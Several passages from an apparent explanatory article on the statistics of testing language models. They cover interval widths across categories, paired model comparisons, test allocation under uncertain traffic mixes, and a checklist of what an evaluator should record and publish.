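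Suppose $N$ tests are split evenly among $J$ equally common categories, and an interval from $n$ tests has a half-width of $r/\sqrt n$. A single interval from all the tests has a half-width of $r/\sqrt N$. Each category has $N/J$ tests, so its interval has a half-width of $r\sqrt{J/N}$. Averaging the category intervals therefore gives an interval for the overall rate that is at least $\sqrt J$ times as wide as the single interval. It is wider still if the evaluator makes each category's interval stricter so that they all hold at once. With 12 categories, the averaged interval is at least about 3.5 times as wide, and matching the single interval's width takes at least 12 times as many tests.

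This penalty arises because adding the half-widths allows for every category's error being as large as possible in the same direction. Category rates can still be reported without making the overall estimate much less precise. Hait points to sharper methods that combine the evidence across categories before forming the overall interval.

Hait also replayed results from two language models on 57 subjects to see how many paired tests it took to establish which model was better. For a single mix of subjects, the median was 185 to 205 tests. Establishing the same answer for three mixes at once took 285, and giving a two-sided interval for each of the three took 445. Maintaining intervals for all 57 subjects took more than 23,000. The method for all 57 subjects was deliberately conservative, and the three mixes were similar, so these ratios won't apply to every evaluation.

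The middle option is useful when the evaluator isn't sure how people will use the model. Suppose the common category might make up either 90% or 50% of traffic, and the rare category the rest. The evaluator can sample each category in proportion to its largest possible share, which is 90% for the common category and 50% for the rare one. The common category then gets 64% of the tests and the rare one 36%. No test has a weight above 1.4 under either mix, and no other fixed allocation has a lower maximum.

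To claim that the failure rate is below 5% under both mixes, the evaluator can test each mix at the usual 5% error level. If the claim is false, the rate is at least 5% under one or both mixes, and the evaluator can make the claim only if the test result for that mix is wrong. The conclusion also holds for every mix between the two. Separate intervals need a stricter level if they must all be correct at once.

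### What to record and publish

Other people can check or recalculate the estimates only if the evaluator keeps a complete record. It should include:

- the reported rates, their category weights and the sizes of any reserved samples, all fixed before testing;
- the test pools, model version, generation settings and judge, with the date of every change;
- each test in order, with its category, outcome and random seed;
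- the sampling probability of every category at each step, because A's evaluation weights depend on A's probability even when the test comes from B;
- any predictions and evaluation weights, and the earlier results used to set them;
- the planned number of tests or the stopping rule, and every occasion on which someone checked the results;
- the unweighted numbers of tests and failures in each category and stage, beside the corrected estimates;
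- the code for the sampler and the interval, with the coverage it achieved in simulations at realistic failure rates.
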